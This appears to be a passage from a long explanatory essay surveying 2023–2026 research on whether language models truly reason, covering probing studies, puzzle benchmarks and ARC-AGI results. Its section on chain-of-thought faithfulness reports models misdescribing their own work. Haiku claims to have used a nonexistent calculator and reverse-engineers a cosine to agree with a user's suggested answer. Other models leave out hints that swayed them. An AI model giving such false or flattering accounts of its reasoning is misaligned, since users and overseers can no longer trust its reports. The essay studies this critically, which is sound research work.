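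The researchers followed the model's activity at each mention of an action. At first, the pattern for "attack" depended on that word. As the reasoning went on, the patterns for the same action under different names became more alike, while those for different actions became more distinct. The convergence levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, typically when the model stopped examining single actions and started to chain them together.

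To find out whether the change mattered, the researchers averaged the late patterns across all the naming schemes, which should cancel out the effect of the particular words and keep the information about what the action does. They inserted these averages early in the model's work on 100 other puzzles. Accuracy rose by up to 10 percentage points, though the average gain was considerably smaller. In the later layers, the averaged patterns helped more than patterns from a single naming scheme, and random patterns helped least. When the researchers subtracted the refined patterns, accuracy fell 2.9 points further than when they subtracted patterns belonging to the wrong actions.

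But adding random noise to the early layers also improved accuracy. The researchers suggest that the noise disrupted the misleading meanings of the words. If so, some of the gain from steering came from suppressing the usual meaning of "attack" rather than from supplying the meaning "pick up". The better performance of the averaged patterns in later layers is harder to explain that way. Together, these results are decent evidence that the model builds a concept of each action and uses it, but the effects are small and come from one model on one kind of puzzle.

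In one of the fifteen schemes, which used random strings of letters, QwQ-32B recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld and finished in about 2,000 tokens. The model's training data had probably included some version of the mystery puzzles. Kharlapenko and colleagues excluded this scheme from their analysis of representations.

They also fed QwQ-32B's written reasoning to the model it was trained from, and the same convergence occurred, a little more slowly. So the earlier model may already have been able to form new representations, and reasoning training taught it to write at enough length to use that ability.

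### Rules in the middle layers

An AI model could also represent a rule without solving a puzzle. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models short sequences that followed a pattern such as ABBA. "Cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow it but share no words. The researchers trained a probe to recognise the pattern from the model's activity on one set of words and tested it on another. In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, the study's main model, the probe transferred best to the new words, and it became harder to tell which word the model had just read.

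The researchers then removed attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and measured accuracy. In Gemma3-12B-IT, accuracy fell most when they removed the heads they had identified as combining information, which were mostly in the middle layers. It fell less when they removed random heads, and least when they removed heads that mainly preserve information. Four other models showed the same general trend.

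The probe result is direct evidence against the worry that models only track words, since the two vocabularies don't overlap. The removal experiment supports this result less than it seems to, because it used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It shows that components in the middle layers matter for arithmetic word problems, but not that a model solves them with the kind of representation the probe found for ABBA.

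In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the representation and carried out the intervention on the same task. In this task, called a reverse dictionary, a model reads example descriptions paired with words, then has to name the thing in a new description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". Llama-3.1 70B got 75% right after one example and 88% after 24. From the middle layers onward, the differences between concepts lay mostly within a limited set of directions, which the researchers call a conceptual subspace.

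They corrupted the description in the question, which made the right answer much less likely, and then restored only the part of the activity inside the subspace. They measured success by

share recovered = (log p_patched − log p_corrupted) / (log p_clean − log p_corrupted)

where p is the probability of the right word. If corruption lowers the probability of "moon" from 0.8 to 0.001 and the patch raises it to 0.7, the share recovered is 98%. The best result in the experiment was also 98%, at about layer 42, and random subspaces of the same size did much worse. When the researchers corrupted the examples instead of the question, the patch recovered up to 91%.

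The 98% is less decisive than it sounds, because the model may already have computed the answer "moon" by layer 42, in which case the patch only copies the answer across. Another experiment is more informative about structure. The researchers took the difference between the model's representations of two concepts after one set of examples, translated it into the subspace for a second set, and added it there. The model's answer shifted towards the new concept almost as strongly as when the difference came from the second set itself. The relations between concepts therefore seem to stay much the same in different contexts.

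Deleting the subspace lowered the log-probability of the right word by more than 1 at the layers where it had the most effect, which would reduce a probability of 0.8 to less than 0.3. Performance didn't collapse, so the model has other routes to the answer, much as Haiku had a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

### Inferring a hidden rule

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, compared models with people on a task that distinguishes learning a rule from learning individual answers. The player sees one of four nonsense words, chooses left or right, and wins money if the choice is correct. Then, without warning, all the correct answers reverse. A player who has learned four separate facts must relearn each one, but a player who has grasped that there are two sets of rules can infer from one mistake that the rules have switched,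 and get the next word right.

Both people and models sometimes did this, but people did it significantly more often. In the sessions where it happened, accuracy after the first mistake rose from nearly zero to over 90% for people and to about 80% for models. Before further training, the open models did it in only 16.2% of sessions. Larger models did it more often than smaller ones, and commercial models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally did better than open ones.

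The researchers then examined how the open models represented the hidden rule. They trained a decoder, a kind of probe, to tell the two sets of rules apart using the model's activity on some of the words, and tested it on the others. The decoder was right 85% of the time in sessions with successful inference and 75% in the rest. In both, the word the model had seen could be decoded with about 99% accuracy. So the successful sessions differed from the rest in having a representation of the rule that applied to any word. Earlier recordings from the human hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, showed a similar geometry when people made this kind of inference.

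Zeng and Wang also trained models to have this geometry, without training them to predict the game. The share of sessions with successful inference rose from 16.2% to 43.2%. Accuracy rose by about 21 points when they shaped only the higher layers. It rose by about 5 points when they shaped only the lower ones, which was not statistically significant. This is evidence that the geometry helps, but it is less conclusive than evidence from changing a running model, because the training sorted the model's activity by which hidden rule was in force and so may also have taught the model something about the task.

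Ordinary training on other sequences from the game worked even better, raising the share to 76.1%. The models could evidently make the inference but usually didn't. Failing in one session is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a concept, and even a model that succeeds may not use the concept next time.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The strongest evidence on the other side concerns a model that predicted orbits extremely well. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law relating force to mass and distance, which also applies to problems that the ellipses don't cover. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained on orbits would also go from predicting them to learning the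 law behind them.

They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, given only as sequences of coordinates. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation that the predictions account for) above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, using a small sample of true values. A network that had already represented masses and distances should have found this easy, because Newton's law computes the force from them:

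F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The predicted forces were inaccurate. The researchers searched for a formula that would fit them and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. None made physical sense. In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. The task was possible, because a simple method that started from the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

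Vafa's team found something similar with the board game Othello. They trained networks on lists of moves and then had them reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed the same legal moves as the correct ones. The networks had kept as much information about the board as predicting the next move required. Training on moves also helped with a different task. One of the networks, a transformer, later learned to judge which colour had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for an identical network that hadn't been trained on any games.

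Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the orbit model's failure to its design. It cut each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so two neighbouring positions were at first as unrelated as two random words, and even after long training its internal map of space was imprecise. A network can't compute a force from distance if it doesn't represent distance well. Liu's team used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to keep errors from building up. With a long context window, their transformer then fitted ellipses to the whole past orbit, as Kepler did. When they limited its context to the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newton's forces.

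Transformers can learn the law, but whether they do depends on choices that have little to do with how well they predict. The researchers chose the short window because they knew that Newton's equations need only the latest positions, and nobody can give a network this kind of help with a law that is still unknown.

It is unclear how much of this applies to frontier models. The orbit model was tiny and trained only on coordinates, whereas a large language model has been trained on physics textbooks and can state Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the rest. The prompt mentioned a planet orbiting the sun but didn't say that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The test covered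 only five solar systems and used one prompt, so it can't establish much about those models, and still less about their successors, but it suggests that a model can state a law and still fail to recognise when it applies.

The orbit study weakens the argument that if a model predicts accurately, it has grasped the underlying law. It does less to weaken the conclusion from the Dallas experiment, which relied on changing a representation and not on the accuracy of the answer.

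Familiarity also seems to affect how LLMs process a problem. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* that activity in the last layer concentrates in fewer dimensions as problems get harder. When they trained a small model from scratch, activity spread out again for the material it had mastered. This is a correlation, and it would hold whether the model reasoned about unfamiliar problems or guessed.

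### Whether the written steps show how a model got its answer

Reading a chain of thought is far easier than tracing features, but the text may not show how the model reached its answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful when its steps correspond to the process that produced the answer.

Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 is a clear example of an unfaithful explanation. Without writing out any steps, it ran two computations in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other found the last digit from a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. Anthropic suggests that Haiku learned to explain arithmetic by imitating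 people's explanations, and learned to do arithmetic separately, with no explanation to copy.

That explanation came after the answer, whereas the steps a model writes before answering may or may not match its internal computation, depending on the problem. When Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, Lindsey and colleagues found that it computed the square root of 64, as it had written. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute unaided, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the researchers found no trace of a calculation. When the user also suggested that the final answer, five times the cosine, was 4, Haiku divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. Changing the suggestion changed the steps to match, but in the square-root problem Haiku kept to the right answer whatever the user suggested.

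Researchers can use hints like this to measure faithfulness without looking inside the model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Where the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

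Other tests give very different figures, even for the same model. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, against 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. In the paper's own newer tests, the overall rate was 69.7% or 82.6%, depending on which classifier judged the texts. A model has no single rate of faithfulness, since the result depends on the hint, the question and the classifier. The tests do seem fairly consistent in showing that reasoning models acknowledge influences more often than other models do.

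The problem also occurs without planted hints. A model that answers yes to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time, can't have reached both answers by sound argument. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports such inconsistencies on standard benchmarks, though they were less common in reasoning models.

A model reads its own chain of thought as it writes, so the text can affect the answer as well as report how the model reached it. Some researchers therefore test the chain of thought as they would test an internal representation, by changing it and checking whether the answer changes. They cut it short, insert a mistake or paraphrase it. If an error inserted in step three carries through to the answer, the model was relying on step three. A model that is influenced by a hint it never mentions may still depend on the steps it does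 write.

People misdescribe their own thinking as well. Native speakers of English say "big red bus" and never "red big bus", and most of them couldn't give the rule. Haiku likewise misdescribed how it added 36 and 59, but the method it used was a general one. The feature that combines a final 6 with a final 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It was active again in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Haiku had to add 36 to 1959 to get the year of publication. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two final 9s, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

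Inventing the cosine still took some reasoning, because Haiku had to work out which value would lead to the user's answer. That reasoning was about how to agree with the user, not about the cosine. For the imaginary calculator, however, the method revealed no computation behind the claim. All three explanations were false but sounded plausible, so a reader could not have distinguished them by the text alone.

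## How models handle altered and misleading problems

Researchers test whether models depend on familiar problems by changing a problem's surface details, keeping its structure, and measuring how far accuracy falls. But the new version may be harder, so a good test needs a control, such as people who attempt both versions.

### Early failures

Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave GPT-4 and other models familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules. One was addition in base 9, where "10" means nine and 27 + 62 = 100 (in base 10, 25 + 56 = 81). GPT-4 was almost perfect in base 10 and much worse in base 9. It also did worse on other altered tasks, such as chess with the knights and bishops swapped. It still solved some altered problems, so part of its skill carried over.

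Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding* describes a similar test that Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave to both people and GPT models. If abcd becomes abce, then ijkl should become ijkm. The researchers then changed the order of the alphabet. If b and u trade places, for example, the letter after t is b, so qrst should become qrsb. People did well with both alphabets, so the altered version was evidently manageable for anyone who understood the idea of a next letter. Every GPT model tested did worse with the altered alphabet than with the normal one.

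Apple's GSM-Symbolic study (2024) changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems, which usually lowered models' scores somewhat. In some problems it also added an irrelevant detail. In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Details like this lowered accuracy by as much as 65 percentage points. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost 17.5 points. School problems rarely contain numbers that the solver doesn't need, which may be why the models used the irrelevant ones.

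Reasoning training has reduced some of these losses, as QwQ-32B's results on Mystery Blocksworld showed. But models still have trouble with unfamiliar number systems. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 all did worse at adding binary numbers than decimal ones. Unfamiliarity may not be the only reason, since it is also easy to lose one's place in a long row of ones and zeros.

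### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, another Apple team kept the rules of its problems fixed and increased their size. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles and checked every move with a simulator:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disc may move at a time, and a larger disc may never rest on a smaller one.
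- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row must swap sides by sliding or jumping into the one empty space.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat. An actor may not be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model. They took 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens per answer. On the easiest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

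When the prompt included the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, the models only had to follow instructions, but they still failed at about the same puzzle sizes.

Solution length didn't explain which puzzles were hard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training. If that explains the failure, it would be a sign of pattern matching, but River Crossing may also be harder because it offers more choices at each move.

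### Impossible crossings and very long answers

Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a paper written largely with Claude Opus, that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three people, but the study had counted every answer to these puzzles as a failure. Apple's revised paper leaves them out. It adds that the models were mostly failing by the time there were three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved, so the mistake affected only part of the result.

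Lawsen's other objection was that the Tower of Hanoi needs extremely long answers. To move n discs, a player must move the n − 1 smaller discs out of the way, move the largest disc, and then move the smaller ones back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

Fifteen discs therefore need 32,767 moves. At Lawsen's estimate of about 10 tokens per move, the list would take 327,670 tokens, five times the limit. The last column below shows the chance of a perfect list for an imaginary model that has a 99.5% chance of getting each move right, independently of the others.

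| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 86% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | about 1 in a billion |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

The list of moves for thirteen or more discs doesn't fit within 64,000 tokens, and the revised paper drops those sizes. But the models' accuracy collapsed at around eight discs, where the list needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and argues that the models chose to stop early. In someone else's replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

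The need to save space explains some short answers but not the wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues found that in the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255. A model that was only saving space would have written correct moves until it stopped.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs. They were usually right and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are well known and probably in the training data. The models could produce the method, possibly from memory, but the original test measured whether they could carry it out step by step without running a program.

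### Why long solutions fail

The table's last column shows that accuracy can collapse even if the model works the same way at every puzzle size. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so even with a small error rate per move, almost every list soon contains a mistake.

Raju and Netrapalli tested a more careful version of this explanation. They asked models for the first c moves of a ten-disc puzzle and gave them a simple rule for finding each move. They also numbered the discs in random order, so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy collapsed as c increased, much as in Apple's study. In their account, small imprecisions in the model's attention build up over a long text until a wrong token wins. These errors aren't independent, so the simple calculation in the table fits the data badly. Their own formula for the accuracy a has two adjustable numbers: r, the level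 of noise, and q, roughly the number of ways to go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 moves, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200.

The formula fitted most of their results from about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks. That alone is limited support, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many smooth declines. A more direct test used labels giving each digit's place, which should help if the models lose track of which digit is which. With these labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

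The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro's ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they made it follow one method, the formula worked. If they are right, the model could apply a general procedure but didn't always do so unprompted. (Netrapalli works at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini.)

Apple's team had considered a different kind of random error. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so a long list gives them many chances to pick a bad one. The researchers made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token, and its accuracy still collapsed. This rules out unlucky picks as the main cause, but leaves open Raju and Netrapalli's explanation, in which the error occurs before the model picks a token.

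If small errors are the problem, correcting them should allow much longer solutions. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They used fairly small models without reasoning training. Each call to a model produced a single move, and the harness repeated the call until one answer led every other by k votes. If a model is right with probability p and there is only one likely wrong answer, the vote is right with probability

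1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If p is 0.99, the system would make about 10,000 mistakes in a million moves without voting. If an answer needs a four-vote lead to be chosen, each decision has about a 1 in 100 million chance of being wrong, so the system has a 99% chance of finishing the whole puzzle correctly. But the system's designers had already divided the task into steps, so its success isn't evidence that a model would organise the work this way itself.

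Dividing the task doesn't always help. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, without voting. It still began to fail at around eight discs. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled with as few as four discs and often moved the same discs back and forth without making progress. Very long answers therefore can't fully explain these failures.

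The same study had much better results with solvable River Crossing puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four people, which takes nearly 200 crossings. The solution is a simple routine in which one pair takes each of the other pairs across in turn, so nobody is ever separated from their agent. This routine doesn't work with a boat for three, and the model did worst with a boat of that size and four or five pairs. So it could repeat a simple routine for a long time but had difficulty finding an unusual sequence of moves.

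### Newer models on the puzzles

Newer models fail at higher levels of difficulty. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle with five or more levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, performed steadily across the River Crossing levels, while the other models' performance often collapsed. In the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got through level 4. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems up to level 6, while most of the others began to fail at level 3. No model solved level 5 of a puzzle about measuring water with jugs.

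A sudden collapse in performance as puzzles get harder doesn't by itself show that a model is pattern matching. Utsho and colleagues treat it as a sign of pattern matching because they expect real reasoning to get worse gradually, but a small, constant error rate has the same effect, as they explain when introducing the Tower of Hanoi. The differences between puzzles are better evidence against a single general skill, because a model that led on one puzzle often fell behind on another, which an error rate shared across puzzles doesn't explain.

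Apple's main observation has held up. Reasoning models that know a method can fail to carry it out over a few hundred steps, and giving them the method doesn't fix this. The finding that they struggle with short but unusual puzzles has also partly held up. But the stronger conclusion, that the models lack general reasoning, doesn't follow from a collapse in accuracy. Shojaee and colleagues didn't compare the models with people, and many people who understand the Tower of Hanoi would make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves.

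### Stating a concept and using it

Knowing how to solve the Tower of Hanoi is different from carrying out the method many times. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis and colleagues looked for a similar gap in tasks that take only a step or two. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. When a model defined a concept correctly, which happened 94% of the time, the researchers asked it to recognise, write and edit examples. In one case, GPT-4o explained a rhyme scheme correctly but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

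The study reports a failure rate of 55% for recognising examples and 40% for each of the other tasks. The recognition task had only two options, so the researchers doubled its error rate to make guessing count as total failure. The models were wrong on about 28% of the recognition questions. That is still a lot for concepts they had just defined, and definitions are easy to memorise. However, the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and most had no reasoning training.

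Researchers at Brown University had models and people work out new rules from examples, so that they could not rely on memorised definitions. The Debrief's *Large Language Models Rival Humans in Learning Logical Rules, New Study Finds* reports that participants saw sets of coloured shapes and had to decide which were "wudsy". They learned the right answers after each round. The hidden rule might be "blue objects" or something harder, such as "same shape as the yellow object".

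By the last quarter of the trials, GPT-4 was 90.8% accurate on rules built from "and", "or" and "not", compared with 93.2% for people. Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google, reached 96.9%. The models did worse on rules about relations between objects.

GPT-4 also had to state its rule before it classified new objects, and on the simpler rules 96.3% of its answers agreed with the rule it had stated. This is the opposite of what Mancoridis and colleagues found, perhaps because GPT-4 had formed these rules itself. But GPT-4 recovered the exact hidden rule only 44.1% of the time, compared with 82.4% for a program designed to combine logical symbols. It tended to join many "and" and "or" conditions where a short rule about relations would have worked. Such a rule can give the right answers for the objects in the test but fail on new ones.

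In *CausalFlip*, Wang, Zhu and Li (2026) designed questions that a model would get wrong if it copied the answer to the most similar training question. They wrote the questions in pairs about the same events but with opposite answers, then put one question from each pair in the training data and the other in the test. For example, the monsoon season increases both umbrella sales and traffic jams. The answer to "Does the monsoon season cause both to increase?" is yes, but the answer to "Do higher umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon?" is no.

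Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, scored 52.4% on questions of this kind after training on the answers alone, about the same as guessing. It scored 89.2% when the training also included reasoning steps. Pure copying would have scored far below 50%, so the lower score shows a failure to learn the causal relations more than a reliance on resemblance. The higher score may overstate what the model learned, because the reasoning steps followed fixed templates. When the researchers added irrelevant text before the steps, accuracy fell by an average of 16 percentage points. The study didn't test any frontier models.

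### People also depend on familiar content

Most of these tests are based on the assumption that someone who really reasons would ignore irrelevant changes in content. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) checked whether people do this by giving 142 people and 46 models short everyday stories with two possible endings. In one story, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, and the two endings are that the soup gets warmer or colder. The stove is a distraction, like the small kiwis, because the soup isn't on it.

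People chose the right ending 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 92% of the time about changes the action caused, such as an empty cup getting wet when Ali pours water into it. Their accuracy fell to 79% on similar stories in which the action was irrelevant. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% overall and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, so both did better than people on problems with many misleading details.

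Changing one noun could change most people's answers. When Ali turned on the stove while coffee was on the table, 79% of people said the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same about stew. This may partly be sensible interpretation, because a story that mentions stew and a stove suggests that Ali is about to heat the stew. But that can't explain the mistakes about directions. If a painting is north of Ali and he turns around, it is still north of him. People answered only 58% of such questions correctly when the object was nearby, and 64% when it was distant, such as a city.

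Carelessness doesn't explain most of the errors either. In a second group, people who got a question wrong were much more likely to get it wrong again later, and some wrote justifications for their wrong answers.

Many models made the same mistakes. Gemma-4-12b, a small open model, matched people best. Its average results on the different kinds of story had a correlation of 0.89 with theirs, though it was right only 61% of the time. To find out why, Studdiford and Lupyan swapped the activity of single attention heads between versions of a story. Some heads affected the answer mainly when the relation changed, as from "north" to "south", and others mainly when the content changed, as from "painting" to "mountain". Switching off the content-sensitive heads made the model's answers much less like people's, while switching off the relation-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off random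 ones.

This is good evidence that content-sensitive parts of the model produce its human-like errors. It is weaker evidence of how the model gets answers right, because people's accuracy varied with content, and those parts are the obvious place to look for the same variation. The right answers also lost more of their lead over the wrong ones when the researchers switched off content-sensitive heads, but the evidence for this was weaker. Studdiford and Lupyan couldn't examine the internals of GPT-5.2, which was more accurate and less like people. It may represent relations more abstractly or just match patterns better.

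### Whether human error is a fair standard

A model's mistake about stew isn't enough to show that it can't reason, just as people's errors on the Wason selection task aren't enough to show that people can't. The mistake also isn't enough to show that people and models think alike, since models learn from human writing and could pick up human mistakes from it.

Studdiford and Lupyan argue that pattern matching suits everyday life, where details usually matter. A person who hears about stew and a stove is normally right to expect a hot meal. Abstract rules matter more in arithmetic and logic, where people often need diagrams or pen and paper. If they are right, a model's use of patterns is a problem only when the model can't set them aside for a task that requires doing so.

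Human performance is a fair standard for judging whether a model's errors rule out reasoning, provided that people and models work under similar conditions. People should have to answer quickly if the model is limited to one word, and should have paper and time if it can write thousands of tokens. Human performance is a poor standard for deciding whether to trust a model with a calculation, because an engineer needs the right number even when most people would get it wrong.

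It also matters whether the system can find its own mistake. Studdiford and Lupyan cite earlier work by Lupyan in which people who could state the rule for even numbers sometimes classified 798 as odd. They still had the concept, and could have corrected themselves by looking at the last digit. A model that makes this kind of mistake should also get a chance to check its answer.

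## Unfamiliar games and unsolved mathematics

A reworded puzzle may still resemble something in a model's training data. Memory helps less with a game that only its designers have seen, or with a mathematical problem that nobody has solved. By late 2026 the best models had succeeded at both.

### Grid puzzles

In 2019 the computer scientist François Chollet released the puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1, which test how well a system picks up a new rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the same change to a new grid. In a simple puzzle, the first grids might contain green outlines on a black background. In the second grids, the cells inside the outlines are yellow, except in one outline that has a gap, where they are still black. The rule is to turn completely enclosed cells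 yellow.

Language models did badly on these puzzles for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), said o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier GPT models never had. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. People need about five minutes to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 seconds for one from the first set. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first set and 95.8% on the second in November 2026.

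Some of this progress may have come from practice on similar puzzles. Models receive the puzzles as grids of digits, but while solving one, Google's Gemini 3 referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours that the puzzles use, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, concludes that the model's training data contained many ARC puzzles. The test puzzles were private but similar to the public ones, so a developer could generate millions of lookalikes and train a model on the solutions. The foundation therefore made its next private set different from anything it published. It also replaced the static grids with games, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes as the first major change of format since 2019.

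### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, they can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols such as door keys and flowers. Each game's first level is easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced.

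Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. This is what the foundation means when it says people can solve 100% of the games. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would have scored 48%.

The score rewards players who learn from few actions. If people need h actions for a level (roughly the median among those who completed it) and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

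S = min(1.15, h / a)²

If people need 20 actions and the model needs 50, the ratio is 0.4 and the model scores 0.4², or 16%. Only moves in the game count as actions, however long the model thinks between them. The cap of 1.15 limits how much a model can gain from an unintended shortcut.

Later levels count for more in a game's score, with a weight of 1 for the first level, 2 for the second and so on. In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21. If the level in the example is the fourth, it is worth 4/21 of the game's score, or 19 points, and the model earns only 3 of them. A model can therefore have some success and still get a very low total. If it matched people on the first level of one game in ten and completed nothing else, it would score about 0.5%.

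The best models scored about that much in March 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on private games |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

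Models that did well on the grid puzzles didn't always do well on the games. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

### How the earlier models failed

In spring 2026, ARC Prize studied 160 recorded games by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the models often mistook a new game for a familiar one. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves testing rules that didn't apply. This is what we would expect if the models were matching patterns, because the games looked alike but had different rules.

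The models also identified what an action did without working out how to use it to reach the goal. In one game, Opus found that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two actions to copy the target picture.

A model could complete a level without understanding it. Opus finished the first level of another game in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The mistake didn't matter on that level, but the second level required the player to push shapes into matching places, and Opus never recovered from it.

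These diagnoses rely partly on what the models wrote about their play, which may not reflect how they chose their moves. But the moves also fit the diagnoses, since a player who understood the first level wouldn't have played the second as Opus did.

### The dispute over memory

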